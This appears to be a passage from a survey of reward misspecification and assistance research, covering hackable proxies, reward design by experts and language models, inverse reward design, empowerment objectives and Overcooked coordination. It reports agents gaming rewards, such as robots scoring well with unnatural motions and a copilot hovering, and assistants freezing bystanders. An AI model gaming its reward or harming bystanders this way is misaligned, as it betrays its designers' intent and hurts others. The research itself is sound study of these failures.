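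Useful simplifications can exist when the list of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues stated that, for any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. Suppose the robot can only choose to clean the attic on one, two or three days a week. Every reward function then favours more days, favours fewer days or ranks all three choices equally, so no partial simplification is possible.

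Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. It counts a disagreement even if training would never find the better policy. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because a policy that solved climate change would score badly on dishes, but nobody expects the robot to find that policy. A proxy can therefore be hackable even if no agent ever exploits it. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan and co-authors as evidence of how often agents do exploit proxies. The study built proxies by hand and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

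### Designing rewards by trial and error

Most designers write a reward, train an agent, look at what it does and adjust the reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same of all eight self-driving publications whose authors described their process.

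Booth and colleagues then watched 30 experts work on a small task in which an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can't eat while it is thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The goal is to keep it from being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. The experts chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

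Fifty-three percent of the experts wrote a reward function whose optimal policy departed significantly from the task, even though they knew the exact measure of success. They could have expressed it with a reward of 1 for every step without hunger. But agents can be slow to learn from such a reward, so designers add partial credit for progress.

Booth and colleagues found that the experts typically scored how good each situation was in itself, whereas the algorithm adds the scores up over time. Suppose a designer gives 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.8 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. The best policy can then be never to eat, even though the order of the scores seems sensible. Say a typical cycle is ten steps of eating (1 each), five of walking to the water (−1 each) and five of walking back (0.8 each). It earns 9 over 20 steps, or 0.45 a step.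 An agent that stays by the water, always hungry but thirsty only one step in ten, earns 0.62 a step.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a slight reward for a means can have this effect. If reaching the goal commits the agent to a long stretch without reward, the agent may collect more reward on average by staying at the step before the goal. People seem to find it hard to stop giving partial credit. In a later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 10 of 11 participants chose rewards that gave partial credit over rewards given only for success.

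Booth and colleagues also found that 68% of the experts had overfitted the reward to their own algorithm or settings, so that it did well with the learner they tested but worse than some other reward across a wider range of learners. In a separate experiment, they compared 5,196 reward functions for a version of the task and found that the functions' ranking under one learning algorithm or setting was largely unrelated to their ranking under another. Good behaviour in testing is therefore weak evidence that an agent's reward is right, because a better optimiser may find a flaw in the reward that the first one missed.

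### Rewards written by language models

Language models now do some of this trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes reward code, a reinforcement-learning algorithm uses it to train a simulated robot, and the language model revises the code after feedback on the results. The paper scores the robots with the benchmark's own reward, which the language model doesn't see when it writes the code. Two authors also watched videos and rated whether each robot did the task and whether it did so in the way they expected.

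For walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the training caused this, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned comparable scores, so the problem was the benchmark's reward. In another task, a robot that scratches a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

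The study had only two raters, both of them authors, so it can't show how often such failures occur. Their judgements of whether a robot had completed the task had a correlation of 0.83, compared with only 0.54 for naturalness. This suggests that people agree less about how a robot should do a task than about whether it has finished, which makes the manner harder to write into a reward and easier to omit.

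### How contracts get by with gaps

People have the same difficulty when they hire each other. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a reward function with an employment contract. A complete contract would state the worker's reward for every action in every circumstance. Economists consider such a contract generally impossible to write, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some of what matters. Sometimes the parties also leave a gap deliberately and plan to renegotiate when they know more.

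Yet incomplete contracts mostly work. Suppose someone is paid for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in the way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase anyway. A robot with the same payment as its reward function would knock it over if that were quicker. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute the difference to terms that the contract implies but doesn't state. The worker knows that if she breaks the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or her reputation, or feel ashamed. If the parties disagree about what the contract implies, a court can decide.

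They propose that an assistant learn to predict whether the community would judge an action wrongful in the circumstances, and that its reward include a penalty for such actions. They don't think engineers could just list the community's norms. For example, if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody minds if the vase gets broken, unless it is sacred to those patients. Learning norms also differs from learning one person's preferences, because a norm is a pattern in how a group responds.

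The comparison has several limits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that paying damages or losing a job has no obvious equivalent for a program. They see a closer parallel in guilt and shame, which people feel even when nobody has caught them. But the program's counterpart to these feelings, a predictor of disapproval, is itself a proxy. An assistant that optimises hard against it may find wrongful actions that the predictor doesn't flag, whereas a worker who walks around a vase isn't looking for wrongs her conscience would miss. The community's norms also may not settle what this particular human wants, such as whether she prefers a tastier soup or a cleaner kitchen.

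Lessons about incentives also carry over only in part. Economists have shown that if a worker has two tasks and the employer can measure only one, it may be best to reward the measurable task weakly. A teacher on a fixed salary, for example, has less reason to teach to the test than one paid by test results. This works because teachers have other aims, which they can pursue more freely when the incentive is weaker. In the kitchen example, halving the reward for taste would not change the behaviour, since the same policy maximises $x$ and $x/2$. Weaker rewards help only if the reward function contains something else to pursue. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a self-driving car with a reliable reward for speed and an unreliable one for cooperating with other drivers. In that case, it may be necessary to reward speed less.

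### Reading the written reward as evidence

An assistant can also treat a written reward as a clue to what the designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the idea that designers choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. If $w^*$ stands for the true weights on the features of a path and $\tilde w$ for the weights the designer wrote, they assume

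$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\Bigl(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,w^* \cdot \phi(\xi) \mid \tilde w\,\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Here $\phi(\xi)$ counts the features of a path $\xi$, such as steps on grass, and the average is over the paths a robot would take in the training environment if it followed $\tilde w$. A larger β means assuming the designer is better at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible $w^*$.

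In their example, Alice trains a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass, and the robot later meets lava. The training environment had no lava, so any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there. Her reward therefore doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava. Suppose the robot considers weights of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely, and a short cut across the lava saves 2 points. A robot that takes Alice's reward literally crosses because the reward gives lava a weight of 0, and one that maximises expected reward also crosses because the weights average 0. Only a robot that plans for the worst case goes round, since crossing might be worth −8.

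In grid-world tests with lava, the cautious robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a separate sensor reading for each terrain, and mostly avoided it when it had only raw observations. All methods did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had learned only the other terrains and sometimes mistook lava for the target.

This caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer instead. Planning for the worst case also requires a reference point, such as staying put, because the zero of a reward is arbitrary. The method involves solving many planning problems, and it can't help if the true reward lies outside the set that the robot considers.

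Booth and colleagues regard their experiments as support for treating rewards as observations of the designer's intent, but their results also make that intent harder to infer. Inverse reward design infers what the designer wanted from the behaviour that a reward would produce in training, and about half of the experts wrote rewards whose optimal behaviour was wrong in the environment they were designing for. A robot that assumed an ideal learner would draw the wrong conclusion from such a reward. It would do better to model the learner the designer actually tested, including its flaws.

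### Staying close to a trusted policy

If people already trust some way of behaving, an engineer can limit how far the assistant departs from it. When engineers fine-tune language models on human preferences, they commonly subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model's answers become less typical of the original model. In the kitchen, the trusted behaviour might be the current routine, with taste at 0 and hygiene at 4. If the assistant may raise taste by at most 2, it reaches the best attainable utility, 9.50. If it may raise taste by up to 8, it still ends at −6. The right limit depends on the human's utility function, including the part the designer left out, and a limit that is certain to be safe may prevent most of the benefit.

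A trusted policy also provides a more lenient standard for judging a proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a 2024 definition for proxies that correlate with the true reward under the trusted policy. Such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the trusted policy. Suppose taste meets the correlation requirement and hygiene can't fall below 0. The assistant then ends at a utility of 8.94, no worse than the current routine, so taste is not hackable by this definition. It is still hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, because utility fell from 9.50 to reach that point.

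Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stronger restriction, under which the assistant must leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. But the kitchen's whole budget is already in use, so the assistant couldn't raise taste. Somebody would also have to ensure that the assistant preserves unlisted attributes.

### Correcting the reward during the task

The first reward matters less if the human can replace it while the assistant works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let her check the state of the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, change it or switch the assistant off. At each check, she rewards the attributes her utility is most sensitive to. They prove that her utility keeps rising until the most sensitive omitted attribute matters as much as those in the proxy. In the kitchen example, she rewards taste until both scores are 2 and then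 stops the assistant, with her utility at its maximum of 9.50.

The proof requires that the assistant never wastes resources, meaning that it lets hygiene fall only to improve taste. Without this condition, an assistant could ruin hygiene for a tiny gain in taste, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The assistant must also work slowly enough that little changes between her checks. If she first checks when taste has reached 8, her utility is already −6. Finally, the assistant must let her make the change, and the off-switch game models whether it would.

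The human must also notice a problem that nobody had thought to mention. Dirt in a kitchen is easy to see once it builds up, but other harms are not. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, raters judged whether a robot had completed its task. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score for simple manipulation, such as pressing a button, but only 0.36 for robots that assist patients. The paper attributes the difference partly to quantities such as contact force, which are hard to judge from a video. Someone watching the robot scratch the patient's arm might have seen no reason to correct it.

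## Assisting by widening the human's options

A designer's reward function may leave out something the human cares about, and an assistant that infers her reward, as in an assistance game, may infer the wrong one. Some researchers therefore propose helping her without estimating her goal. The assistant instead tries to increase her empowerment, a measure of how much her actions can influence what happens next. For example, if heavy boxes block a hallway, it can clear them without knowing which room she is heading for.

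### A corridor with one door

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. Suppose a person in state $s$ takes a sequence of actions $A$ and ends up in state $S_T$ after $T$ steps. Her empowerment is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A)}\;\bigl[\,H(S_T \mid s) - H(S_T \mid A, s)\,\bigr]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and equals $\log_2 n$ when $n$ outcomes are equally likely. The bracketed term is the mutual information between her actions and the final state, or how much knowing her actions reduces uncertainty about that state. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions, whether or not she would ever choose that way. If nothing happens at random, empowerment is $\log_2$ of the number of final states she can reach.

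In one example, a corridor three squares long has a door at its right-hand end that leads to a room two squares long. The human stands beside the door, and at each step she can move left, move right or stay.

| Door | Places within one step | Empowerment | Places within two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | 2 | 1 bit | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Open | 3 | 1.58 bits | 5 | 2.32 bits |

An assistant that maximises her empowerment opens the door without knowing whether she wants to go through it. If the door jams half the time, her one-step empowerment is 1.17 bits, because trying the door no longer determines where she ends up. If a crowd carried her along at random, she might reach as many places, but her empowerment would be zero because her actions would not affect where she ended up.

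### AvE and the spread of reachable states

*AvE* (assistance via empowerment; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tests the idea in a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated human. The assistant can move the blocks but can't see her goal. It simulates 1,000 random sequences of moves, counts the distinct final positions of the human and the blocks, and takes the logarithm of that count. The comparison assistant infers her goal from her movements. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which she reached the goal and the average number of steps in those trials.

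| Assistant | Human trapped in a corner | Human trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidate goals, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Goal inference, two candidate goals, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |

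Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the human's true goal. The human then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence about the goal, so it never moved the block. An assistant that maximised the human's empowerment would have moved it. However, when the assistant had a short, correct list of candidate goals, goal inference was as reliable as maximising empowerment, and faster.

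Counting states is impossible when positions are continuous, and exact calculation is too slow for an assistant that learns while a person is using it. Du and colleagues therefore replace empowerment with a simple proxy. From the current state, the program simulates a few random sequences of actions and computes the variance of the final positions. In the grid, an assistant using this proxy also freed the human in at least 99% of trials, but she needed 6.71 to 8.79 steps on average.

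Variance can rank situations differently from empowerment. If a person can reach only the two ends of a line ten units long, with equal probability, the variance is 25 and her empowerment is 1 bit. If she can reach all eleven whole-number points, the variance falls to 10 but her empowerment rises to 3.46 bits. Random disturbances also increase variance without giving her any control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the variance proxy assumes noise is small and similar everywhere.

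Twenty people then tested the proxy by playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site with three thrusters. A software copilot could override the player's inputs. It was rewarded for landing at the right site but had to infer the site from the player's last 20 inputs. Each person played 50 rounds with this copilot and 50 with one whose reward also included the variance, multiplied by 0.001. The average success rate rose from 17% to 33% with the second copilot. Players found that it made parts of the task easier, mainly because it kept the craft slow and stable. They also rated their control higher, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions.

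The copilot still had a stated objective, since most of its training signal came from successful landings. When Du and colleagues gave the variance too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft that has landed can no longer go anywhere else.

### Learning empowerment from data

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) presents Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), a method that uses the human's actual actions instead of simulating random ones. The paper defines effective empowerment as the mutual information between the human's current action and a future state, summed over the episode with later steps discounted. The program picks the future state at random, usually a few steps ahead but sometimes many.

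The method works as follows:

1. The human and the assistant act together, and the program stores what happens.
2. A neural network turns each situation and each future state into a list of numbers. Training makes a situation's list match the future that actually followed it better than futures taken from elsewhere in the data.
3. The program trains one version of the situation's list with the human's action included and another without it. The difference between their matches with a future state $s^+$ estimates, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more likely her action made that future:

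$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^H, a^R)}{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R)}$$

4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the assistant with this estimate as its reward, and the cycle repeats.

If she is equally likely to step left, stay or step right through an open door, each action makes its result three times as likely as before, so her effective empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, as in the corridor. But if she always steps right, her action is predictable and carries no information, so her effective empowerment is zero whether the door is open or shut. The assistant then has no reason to open the one door she wants. The method therefore works only if the human's actions vary.

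Myers and colleagues prove a link between effective empowerment and the human's unknown reward. Let $J$ be her expected return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged over all the reward functions she might have. Then

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

for a long enough horizon, where $e$ is about 2.72. The proof assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with parameter β, that every state stays reachable, and that her reward function comes from a uniform distribution in which no state is more likely to matter than another. With β = 5, an effective empowerment of 0.5 guarantees an average return of at least 0.38.

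This is a lower bound on the average return, so raising empowerment need not raise the return, and the return may fall for the particular human being helped. The uniform distribution also depends on how the designer divides the world into states. If the designer divides the pantry into a hundred states but makes the dining table a single state, then under the uniform distribution the human probably cares more about the pantry.

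The proof also relies on a horizon so long that her current action no longer affects where she will be at the end of it. The action is informative about the distant future only because it is evidence of her reward, which continues to shape what she does. In this limit, effective empowerment measures how well her actions reveal what she wants, rather than the kind of control that an open door gives her.

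The experiments used only simulated humans. In the grid from *AvE*, ESR did about as well as the older method with two blocks and much better with five to ten, where the older method did worse than acting at random. Myers and colleagues also tested ESR in Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and serve soup. A network trained to imitate people played the human's part, and the table gives the average reward.

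| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR did best in every kitchen, but the reward-inference method hardly beat random actions in any of them, so the comparison doesn't show how ESR would do against a reward-inference method that worked. In one episode, the ESR assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot. It followed her lead even though a second pot was nearly full and finishing that soup looked quicker.

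### Writing only the predictable part

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies the idea to a coding assistant that suggests how a program might continue. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part the assistant guessed wrong. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable code and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

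To make a training example, the algorithm cuts a finished program at a random point. A language model estimates the probability of the actual continuation from only the text before the cut. The algorithm keeps the longest stretch whose total probability stays above $2^{-\eta}$, where the engineer sets η. Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50, each given the text before it. The running product is 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.42. With η = 0.32, the cutoff is 0.80, so the assistant learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

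Ellis and colleagues justify this with an inequality: a word can't carry more information about the rest of the program than there is uncertainty about the word itself. A predictable word therefore has low effective empowerment, and the programmer loses little if the assistant writes it. But an unpredictable word doesn't always have high effective empowerment. A variable's name may be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does, yet the assistant would stop there too.

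The training data were 4,138 programming problems, each with one attempted solution by the language model Gemma-3-27B. The same model then simulated the programmer in a test on 554 other problems, accepting or rejecting suggestions and adding its own code. With a small Llama model as the assistant, the pair solved 17.6% of the problems after Empower training, compared with 6.4% with the untrained assistant and 7.0% with the best baseline, which learned to write the next 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Ellis and colleagues did not test the simulated programmer working alone. When a larger Llama model wrote the training solutions and simulated the programmer, the pair again solved more problems with Empower than with any baseline.

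In a double-blind study, 18 people worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One was Empower and the other was the untrained model limited to 20 tokens.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Gave more relevant suggestions | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
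| Share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The difference in relevance was not statistically significant, but the differences in preference, acceptance and deletions were. Multiplying the number of suggestions by the share accepted gives about 17 accepted suggestions per person for Empower and 21 for the untrained model. People preferred the assistant from which they accepted fewer suggestions, probably because it interrupted them less. Ellis and colleagues don't report whether Empower helped people solve the problem. The version people used had η = 4, so it could write any stretch with a total probability above about 6%, a much looser limit than the 80% in the simulations.

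### When she doesn't want more options

Someone who wants one thing quickly may find an empowering assistant unhelpful. Suppose a cook has one pot, with onions and tomatoes ready. She can make either soup while the pot is empty, so she has 1 bit of empowerment, which falls to zero once the onions are in. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would never put them in for her, for the same reason that the lander's copilot hovered. Du and colleagues accept that inferring the goal is better when it can be done accurately, and suggest combining the two approaches. Empower partly avoids the problem, because once she has chosen onion soup, the remaining steps are predictable and the assistant can carry them out.

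Empowerment also includes influence over things that nobody cares about. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that an assistant maximising empowerment can prefer to give the human such influence rather than controls that would let her reach every goal she might have. For example, a kitchen lamp with 1,024 colours adds 10 bits of empowerment, while a choice between two soups adds 1 bit, even if she cares only about the soup.

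Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, reply to this kind of criticism by counting goals instead of states. For each goal $g$ in a list of possible goals, $C_g$ is the probability that the human would attain it if she tried, with later success counting for less. Her power is then

$$I = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,2}$$

where squaring favours a few reliable options over many doubtful ones. (Heitzig and Potham allow any exponent above 1 and suggest 2.) The lamp no longer dominates if the list has no separate goal for each colour. The estimate of $C_g$ can also allow for human mistakes, which the original definition of empowerment ignores.

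Some people want fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. They say an assistant shouldn't hinder such a choice, and that doing so is perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment. Their method does favour the futures that people's behaviour leads to over other possible futures, which helps if couples often have children.

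Widening someone's options helps less if she wants protection from her own later choices. Suppose she asks the assistant to lock away the crisps for the evening. If they stay out, she can certainly eat them if she wants to, and she has an even chance of resisting if she tries. By Heitzig and Potham's measure, her power is $\log_2(1 + 0.25)$, or 0.32 bits. If the assistant locks them away, she is certain to get through the evening without them but can't eat them, so her power is $\log_2 1 = 0$. The assistant therefore leaves them out, however weak her willpower. Giving more weight to the goal she endorses would solve this, but one of the axioms behind the formula requires every goal to count equally. The full objective also counts her power later in life, so it could favour locking the crisps away if eating them would damage her health, but this doesn't cover harmless indulgences that she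 would still like to avoid.

Unlocking a cupboard of poison adds an outcome the human could bring about, and an extra outcome never lowers empowerment as originally defined, even if it is harmful. Heitzig and Potham argue that their objective gives an assistant reason to protect people from harm, and it sometimes does when the model includes human error. Suppose she can attain each of $n$ ordinary goals for certain while the cupboard is locked. Unlocking it adds the goal of poisoning herself, but the risk of an accident reduces her chance of attaining each of the others to 99%. The sum in the formula changes from $n$ to $0.98n + 1$. The assistant therefore keeps the cupboard locked if the list has more than about 50 ordinary goals and unlocks it if the list is shorter, so its choice depends on how finely the designer has divided her goals.

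### Harm to bystanders

An assistant that widens one person's options may narrow another's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, study this in a 5-by-5 grid with a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal, earn 1 point and receive a new goal elsewhere. The assistant learns either to maximise the user's effective empowerment or to help the user reach an inferred goal, and its reward does not depend on how the bystander fares.

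Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, first with an assistant that acts at random and then with the trained one. If the total is lower with the trained assistant, that assistant has disempowered the bystander. They generate 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and report the share in which the bystander was disempowered.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising empowerment | Goal inference |
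|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows. The rates are hard to interpret because any drop counts, however small. An assistant that helped and hindered the bystander equally often would score 50%, so most of the figures are weak evidence of systematic harm. The random assistant is also an odd baseline when freezing is allowed, since it too would sometimes freeze the bystander. The 96% figure is much clearer, because it means the goal-directed assistant almost always left the bystander with less influence than random interference did.

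To see how the harm occurred, Yang and colleagues watched episodes from the worst layouts. In one, an assistant that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stayed in it. A third left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never had a goal there. The assistants that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-directed assistant treats these movements as noise to eliminate. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so freezing the bystander gains less.

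One attempted remedy is an assistant that maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 of 110 further layouts, maximising the user's empowerment alone disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. The assistant must also know what actions each bystander can take, which is unrealistic in a crowd.

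A plain sum can still sacrifice one person to another. It prefers 4 bits for the user and none for the bystander to 1.9 bits each. Heitzig and Potham instead combine people's power by a formula that gives more weight to those who have less. In its simplest form it is

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-I_h}$$

where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$. The unequal division then scores −0.09 and the equal one 0.90. This protects the bystander at a cost to the user, and how much the user should give up is a moral question that the designer answers by choosing the formula.

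### A general objective in place of a specific one

With empowerment, the designer doesn't have to find out what a particular person wants. This helps when goals are numerous or hard to infer, as in the grid where goal inference failed half the time. The designer still has to specify an objective, because someone has to decide what counts as an option.

How an assistant counts the human's options depends on how states are described, which determines whether being able to change a lamp's colour counts as much as being able to have soup. The count also depends on how many steps ahead the assistant looks. Suppose it can either clear a pantry, which offers three things within one step, or unlock a storeroom, which offers twenty within ten. It clears the pantry if it looks five steps ahead and unlocks the storeroom if it looks ten. Someone must also choose whose options count, and a system that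 counts actual behaviour or attainable goals needs a model of the human or data about how people act.

Heitzig and Potham reply that these choices are less demanding than learning an individual's preferences. A language model could supply a broad list of human goals, so the assistant would need no data about what this person wants. Their working hypothesis is that an assistant that ignores a person's actual goals can be useful as well as safe, and they leave large-scale tests to a companion paper. But a list drawn from people in general may omit this person's unusual goals. Empower has a similar limitation because it predicts what a programmer will write next, which is close to inferring what she wants, and it bases that prediction on what is typical.

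Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a proxy for the human's reward in an assistance game. Like other proxies, it can fail when an assistant optimises it too hard, as happened with the hovering copilot. To find a weight that avoided the hovering, Du and colleagues tried many values and checked how often simulated players landed. They could do this only because they knew the objective was to land.

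## Training for partners with unstated preferences

A game's stated objective is its score, but the person playing may want something the score leaves out. An assistant trained only on the score has to deal with her wishes from the first move. The general problem is called zero-shot coordination, in which an agent must work with a partner it has never met.

Much of this research uses a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, which Micah Carroll and co-authors turned into a test of human-AI cooperation in 2019. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 papers that use it for zero-shot coordination. Two chefs share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Both earn the same points for each delivery. The score doesn't record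 whether a player minds being blocked, likes to serve the soup herself or would rather cook with tomatoes.

### Why every practice partner cooks onions

In self-play, an agent practises with a copy of itself. The two copies settle on a convention, such as always walking clockwise round a ring-shaped kitchen, and a person who walks the other way gets stuck in front of the agent.

The usual remedy is to train against a varied population. In fictitious co-play (FCP), engineers train several self-play pairs separately, so that the pairs can settle on different conventions. They also keep early and half-trained versions of each agent, so that the pool contains weak players as well as strong ones. They then freeze the pool and train the assistant $\pi_A$ to maximise its average score with partners drawn from it:

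$$\max_{\pi_A}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \text{pool}}\bigl[\,J(\pi_A, \pi)\,\bigr]$$

A later variant, maximum entropy population-based training (MEP), adds a bonus for variety within the pool. (Loftin and colleagues' theory assumes a population that already cooperates well, whereas here the engineers have to build one.)

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao et al., 2023) shows that FCP fails in a kitchen called Distant Tomato. The pair can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but a mixed soup earns nothing. Onion soup scores best because the tomatoes are further away, and every partner in the FCP pool learned to make only onion soup. When a player who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the FCP-trained assistant adds an onion and ruins it.

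Adding more partners of the same kind to the pool wouldn't help, because each one learns to maximise the same score. The partners differ in how they make onion soup and how well, but none of them has a reason to make tomato soup.

### Giving simulated partners hidden rewards

Yu and colleagues' method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), gives some of the simulated partners objectives of their own. The assistant still plays for the score, but the partner maximises a hidden reward that only it can see:

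$$R_w(s, a) = \sum_k w_k\, \phi_k(s, a)$$

Here $\phi_k$ records whether event $k$ happened at that step, and the weight $w_k$ fixes how much the partner likes or dislikes it. The method has four steps:

1. The designers list events and possible weights. In Distant Tomato, picking up an onion can be worth −5, 0 or 5, picking up a tomato 0, 10 or 20, and delivering a soup −10 or 0. The score itself gets a weight of 0 or 1, so some partners don't care about it at all. The eleven entries on the list allow 34,992 different rewards.
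2. A program draws 36 of these rewards at random and trains a partner on each, together with a temporary teammate that plays for the score.
3. The program keeps 18 of these partners, chosen for variety.
4. The designers add 18 ordinary partners from MEP and train the assistant against all 36.

The third step is necessary because different rewards often produce the same behaviour. The program counts how often each event happens with each partner, divides by the highest count for that event, and adds up the differences between two partners. Say three partners handle 30, 27 and 3 onions per game, and 0, 0 and 24 tomatoes. The first two differ by 0.1, while the first and third differ by 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, so if the program starts with the first partner, it adds the third next. When Yu and colleagues kept all the partners, the assistant's score with a simulated human in the Counter Circuit kitchen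 fell from about 107 to between 80 and 89. But keeping them all also reduced the share of ordinary partners from a half to a third, so duplicates may not be the only cause.

Yu and colleagues prove that if a person follows a fixed policy, that policy is a best response under some hidden reward. But every policy is a best response under a hidden reward of zero for everything, so the theorem gives no assurance that a particular list of events covers what people want.

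Unlike the assistant in an assistance game, the HSP assistant is rewarded for the score, whatever its partner wants. When its partner cooks only tomatoes, it helps make tomato soup because that is how it can score. One of Yu and colleagues' test partners keeps putting dishes on the counters. If a person did this because she liked seeing them there, an assistant that took the dishes to serve soup would raise the score but frustrate her.

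### Tests with scripted partners and with people

Yu and colleagues first tested HSP with partners scripted by hand. The table compares it with FCP, MEP and TrajDiv, three methods that train only with partners that play for the score.

| Kitchen | What the scripted partner does | Score with the other methods | Score with HSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant Tomato | Puts only tomatoes in the pot | 15.6 to 23.3 | 277.9 |
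| Distant Tomato | Puts tomatoes in the pot and delivers soup | 164.8 to 180.4 | 234.6 |
| Counter Circuit | Leaves dishes on the counters | 53.0 to 57.2 | 78.5 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Puts onions in the pot and delivers soup | 290.0 to 298.5 | 300.1 |

HSP's advantage is largest where the partner's preference conflicts most with the score and nearly disappears when the partner does what the score rewards. Yu and colleagues checked that the scripted partners behaved differently from the training partners. But putting a tomato in the pot was on their list of events, so the first row measures how well HSP handles a preference its designers had foreseen.

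Sixty volunteers then took part, twelve in each of five kitchens. They played freely with the four assistants and ranked them by helpfulness, then played 24 games for the highest score they could get. In free play, people preferred HSP in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where MEP came first. In the scored games, HSP clearly scored highest in two kitchens. It averaged about 157 in Counter Circuit, against 136 for the next best method, and 383 in Many Orders, against 324.

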